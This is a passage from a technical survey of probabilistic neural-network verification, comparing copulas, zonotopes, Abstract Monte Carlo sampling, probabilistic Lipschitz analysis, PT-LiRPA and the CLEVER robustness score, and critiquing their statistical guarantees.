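An affine layer combines the focal elements of its input neurons in every possible way, so n neurons with N focal elements each give Nⁿ cells. For a layer of 50 neurons, as in the ACAS Xu networks, even two focal elements per neuron give 2⁵⁰ cells, more than 10¹⁵. Each neuron in the next layer can then have up to Nⁿ focal elements, so this number also grows rapidly from layer to layer.

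Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with both the number of neurons per layer and the number of focal elements. They expect an implementation to need careful rules for merging focal elements, and they leave tests on standard benchmarks to future work. It is therefore unknown whether the method can produce useful bounds for a trained network of realistic size.

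### Copulas compared with shared noise symbols

Zonotopes record dependence through shared noise symbols, so the analyser doesn't need to list combinations of neuron values. But a zonotope doesn't specify where the probability mass lies within it, or how the error added at a ReLU depends on the inputs.

A copula records how much mass each combination of focal elements carries. This gives a joint distribution of the outputs, which is useful for properties that involve several outputs. Within each combination, however, the neurons can vary independently, as in ordinary interval analysis. Goubault and colleagues note that the resulting loss of precision gets worse in deeper networks.

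The two representations suit different kinds of dependence. The dependence between inputs comes from outside the network and may be unknown, whereas the network's weights determine how the neurons depend on the inputs. If the inputs of the running example are each uniform but their dependence is unknown, P(y > 1) can be anything from 1/4, when the inputs are always equal, to 1/2, when x2 is close enough to 1 or −1 whenever x1 is between 0 and 1/2.

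The 16 zonotopic cells from the previous section give exactly this range. With them, the analyser proves y > 1 in all four cells where x1 is above 1/2 and rules it out in the eight cells where x1 is negative. The four cells together have mass 1/4 under any dependence, but any one of them could have mass 0, so the analyser has to bound their mass together.

An analyser given the exact distributions of h1 and h2 but not their dependence gets only the interval [1/8, 9/16], even when the inputs are independent. It is therefore better to use an imprecise copula for the inputs and zonotopes to track how the layers transform them. Goubault and colleagues list combining copulas with zonotopes as future work.

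## Combining abstraction with random sampling

Random sampling avoids the exponential growth that limits methods based on boxes, because the number of samples needed to estimate a probability to a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of inputs. *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (Monniaux, 2001) combined sampling with abstract interpretation. The analyser draws random values for the inputs with a known distribution and uses an ordinary sound analysis to cover all possible values of the other inputs.

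### Counting the runs an analysis can't clear

Suppose input x has a known distribution, while input y can take any value in a set Y. We want to bound the probability that some y leads to a bad outcome W. The analyser repeats these steps n times:

1. Draw x at random.
2. Run a sound analysis of the program with this x and all of Y.
3. Count the run if the analysis can't exclude W.

Every x that can lead to W gets counted, perhaps along with some that can't. If k runs count, then

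P(W) ≤ k/n + t,

and the chance that this bound is wrong is at most exp(−2nt²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the draws are independent. To keep the chance of error below ε, the analyser needs n ≥ ln(1/ε)/(2t²) runs. For t = 0.01 and 99% confidence, that is 4.605/0.0002, or 23,026 runs.

Suppose again that x1 in the running example is uniform and an opponent chooses x2 after seeing it. The opponent can then make y exceed 1 with probability 1/2. For a fixed x1, interval analysis gives y ≤ 2·x1 + 2, so it counts every run with x1 > −1/2, which is about 3/4 of them. With zonotopes, s1 = x1 + ε₂ and s2 = x1 − ε₂, so the ε₂ terms cancel in the sum and the upper limit for y simplifies to the exact maximum, 1 + x1. Only about half the runs then count. After 23,026 runs, the bound on the probability is about 0.76 with intervals and 0.51 with zonotopes. Further runs would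 reduce the margin of 0.01 but not the error caused by the imprecision of the intervals.

Monniaux tested a prototype that used intervals and 10,000 runs, which gives a margin of 0.015 at 99% confidence. In one program, x starts at an unknown value among 0, 1 and 2, and five coin flips are added to x. The analyser returned 0.509 as an upper bound on the probability that x ends below 3, and the highest possible probability is 1/2. In another, x starts between −1 and 0, and three uniform numbers from [0, 1] are added to x. The analyser returned an upper bound of 0.859 on the probability that x ends below 1, and the exact value is 5/6, or about 0.833.

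Both programs draw their random numbers in a loop. If the analyser uses one abstract object to cover all passes, it can't use a single drawn value, so it has to allow every possible value for each random call. In the coin program, every run would then be counted. The analyser therefore has to unroll the loop and draw a new value in each pass.

### What the confidence refers to

In a result such as "at most 0.51 with 99% confidence", 0.51 bounds a probability over the program's inputs, while the 99% refers to the analyser's random draws. Each run is sound for the x it draws, but an unlucky sample can contain too few bad values of x, which makes the final bound too low. The soundness condition requires the abstract result to contain the true distribution in every analysis, whereas Abstract Monte Carlo guarantees this only with a probability of at least 99%.

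So one can't repeat the analysis and keep the best result. If each analysis has a 1% chance of error, the lowest of 100 independent bounds is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

However, reducing the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in a billion only increases the number of runs from 23,026 to 103,617. Making the margin t ten times smaller, by contrast, takes a hundred times as many runs. To bound a failure probability near one in a million, t should be about that small too, which takes 2.3 × 10¹² runs.

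Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic for rare events. If an event has probability p, the chance that the abstract analysis flags none of n runs is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. So if it flags none of about 4.6 million runs, we can conclude with 99% confidence that p is at most one in a million. Even one false alarm would weaken this bound.

Monniaux proposes backward analysis as a remedy. If the analysis proves that only inputs in a region R can lead to W, the analyser can sample within R and multiply the result by the probability of R. The margin of error shrinks by the same factor.

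The same idea works with forward analysis. When both inputs of the running example are uniform, the analysis uses the 16 zonotopic cells to prove y > 1 on a quarter of the square and y ≤ 1 on half of it. Only the remaining quarter needs sampling. A margin of error of 0.04 within that quarter is 0.01 over the whole square, so 1,440 runs are enough.

### Robustness for random pairs of inputs

For a network, the unknown input y can be a small change to an image. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, considered changes that arise by chance instead of through an attacker. They call a network f probabilistically robust if two random inputs that are close together usually have similar outputs:

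P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖ given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the input distribution, and k limits how much the network may magnify their difference.

Their algorithm places two copies of the network side by side and works backward from the pairs of outputs that violate the condition. This gives a set of polyhedra that contains every violating pair of inputs, along with some harmless ones. The algorithm then estimates the probability of a violation within each polyhedron by importance sampling, which draws more often from the region of interest and corrects for this by weighting the samples. The paper reports no experiments. It also gives no confidence level for the estimate, so it doesn't state how likely a "robust" answer is to be wrong.

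In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020), Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues noted that the 2019 algorithm had not been implemented and that its number of polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Their method, PROLIP, needs no sampling. It assumes that a generator network produces the inputs from normally distributed numbers, and analyses one box of these numbers at a time. Interval analysis bounds the generator's outputs and then the derivatives of the network under test, which gives a sound value for k. The probability of the box follows directly from the normal distribution.

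In the experiments, the generators took 100 random numbers, and the boxes extended 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 in each direction from a random centre. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the bound on k was between 10 and 18 for the smallest boxes and 115 for the others. For a large CIFAR-10 image classifier, the bound was always above 5 × 10¹⁴, which is too large to be useful in practice. The probability that a random input falls in even one of the largest boxes is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, because each of the 100 numbers falls within its range at most 8% of the time.

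Mangal and colleagues only sketch how to combine boxes into a proof, and their sketch counts a pair of inputs only if both come from the same box. If the boxes are disjoint, the probability that both inputs fall in the same box is at most that of the most probable box, so the search can't succeed unless a single box has probability at least 1 − ε.

### Checking robustness at sampled inputs

A more recent method, from *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025), is closer to Monniaux's. It draws inputs from the data distribution and uses an existing tool to find the distance from each one to the nearest input with a different label. It also records the score κ that the classifier gives its chosen label.

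Suppose that every sampled input with a score of at least κ is robust at distance ρ, meaning that no input within that distance gets a different label. Then, with high confidence, the share of all inputs with such scores that aren't robust at distance ρ is below ε/p, where p is a lower bound on the probability of such a score. This holds simultaneously for all ρ and for all κ up to a limit set by the sample. For ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the sample-size formula requires about 7,000 samples, however many pixels the images have. If ρ and κ were fixed in advance, 459 samples would be enough to bound the probability that an input both has a high score and isn't robust.

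The local tool can be a sound verifier or an attack that searches for a change of label. An attack is much faster but can miss some changes, so the guarantee then covers only those the attack can find.

### Sampling inside the abstraction

These methods select inputs at random, and a sound analysis can then cover everything else. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses samples within the analysis itself. Its method, PT-LiRPA, builds on verifiers that enclose each ReLU between two linear functions, as DeepPoly does. These functions depend on the range of the neuron's input, which sound verifiers often overestimate in deep layers. PT-LiRPA instead passes random points from the input region through the network and starts from the smallest and largest values observed at each neuron.

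These sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the linear functions may fail to enclose the ReLU. In the running example, s1 ranges over [−2, 2]. If the samples lie in [−1.9, 1.9], the upper line is ½(s1 + 1.9). At s1 = 2 this line gives 1.95, which is below the neuron's output of 2. The abstract transformer is then unsound, and the error carries over to later layers.

The paper offers two statistical guarantees. Under the weaker one, the bounds hold for a chosen fraction of the input region. For a single neuron, the formula requires 459 samples to cover 99% of the region with 99% confidence. That number is correct for one end of the neuron's range, but covering both ends together requires 662 samples.

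The stronger guarantee is meant to hold for every input in the region. It uses extreme value theory, which estimates how far a true minimum or maximum lies beyond the sampled one. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest samples, the corrected lower end is

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1),

where p is the allowed chance of error and a describes how quickly values become rare near the minimum. A network with m neurons has 2m such ends, so all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

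Marzari and colleagues added this to α,β-CROWN, a leading sound verifier, and tested it on benchmarks from an international verification competition. The table gives the number of safe, unsafe and unknown cases, with the total time:

| Benchmark | Sound verifier | With PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 42, 3, 0 (26 s) | 42, 3, 0 (16 s) |
| Two-level lattice networks | 15, 17, 0 (90 s) | 15, 17, 0 (92 s) |
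| CIFAR-10 with bias field | 69, 1, 2 (1,554 s) | 71, 1, 0 (409 s) |
| TinyImageNet | 15, 3, 6 (1,430 s) | 21, 3, 0 (426 s) |

PT-LiRPA classified all eight unknown cases as safe, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. In separate tests on ten images per network, it certified changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as the sound verifier CROWN did, and 1.4 to 1.9 times as large as newer sound verifiers did.

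### Problems with the stated confidence

The exponent in the printed correction appears to be wrong. If the chance of a value falling within distance d of the minimum is proportional to dᵃ, the exponent should be −1/a instead of −a. The two agree only when a is 1. A neuron that adds two uniform inputs has a = 2, so a correction meant to give 99% confidence gives only 0.99⁴, or 96%. For a = 10, it gives 37%.

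The paper's small example, with 10,000 samples, also has ranges that are too narrow. One neuron computes 2·x1 + x2 and can reach 7, but its corrected range ends at 6.99. Another can reach 20, but its range ends at 19.92. The final output range was still correct, because the linear functions leave some slack.

A network with more neurons needs a smaller p for the same overall confidence. One of the tested digit classifiers has at least 1,024 hidden neurons, so 99% overall confidence requires p to be below about 0.000005. But Marzari and colleagues found that PT-LiRPA was less precise than a sound verifier on this network once p fell below 0.005. This finding is hard to reconcile with the larger certified changes they report for the same network at 99% overall confidence.

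When the verifier splits the input region, it draws new samples for each part but leaves the stated confidence unchanged. A verdict of "safe" relies on the results for every part, so the chances of error add up. If each of 100 parts has a 1% chance of error, the sum gives an upper bound of 100% on the overall chance of error, which guarantees nothing.

### When a small chance of error is worth accepting

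An earlier dispute concerned CLEVER, a robustness score introduced by *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). CLEVER samples a network's gradients near an input and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest one. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds the inputs before they enter the network. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER gives the same score as for a constant network, even if a small change to the input can change the output. Replacing the jumps in the rounding function with very steep ramps makes it continuous but has almost the same effect on the score.

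CLEVER's developers had checked their statistical assumption with a standard test, which found no significant mismatch between the samples and the assumed distribution for at least 99% of the tested digit images. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that if many perturbed images are sampled, some will probably fall outside a region with misleading gradients, but accepts that layers without a usable gradient need separate treatment. Neither the test nor this reply rules out a steep region that the samples miss.

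The same can happen with sampled ranges. Suppose one neuron computes h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.98) and the next receives 1000·h − 1. On the input square, h is positive only in a corner that has probability 0.00005. All of 10,000 random points miss this corner 61% of the time. When they do, every sample at the second neuron is −1, so the correction has no gap between samples to scale up. The analysis then treats the neuron as always off, although its input can reach 19.

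A missed corner like this adds at most 0.00005 to a failure probability, but a single failure inside it would disprove a claim about every input. Hoeffding's inequality bounds an average without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, whereas estimating a maximum requires an assumption about values that no sample has reached.

High dimensions make such values common. If a neuron adds 784 inputs that each range over [−1, 1], its maximum is 784, but the largest sum among 350,000 uniform samples is typically about 75. The correction therefore has to cover most of the range.

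Marzari and colleagues present PT-LiRPA as a complement to sound verification. They argue that a worst-case verifier rejects a whole region because of one bad input, however unlikely, and that a probabilistic answer is more useful than "unknown". Their argument is reasonable when failures are accidental and moderately rare, and the stated confidence accounts for every estimate. Abstract Monte Carlo meets these conditions easily because it makes only one statistical estimate, at the end. The case for PT-LiRPA is weaker, especially against an attacker, who can look for the inputs that random samples miss.

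Sampling can also speed up an analysis without weakening its guarantee. In Li and colleagues' hull method, an unlucky sample leads only to a poor cut of the input space, which can make the analysis slower or less precise but can't make the final range wrong.
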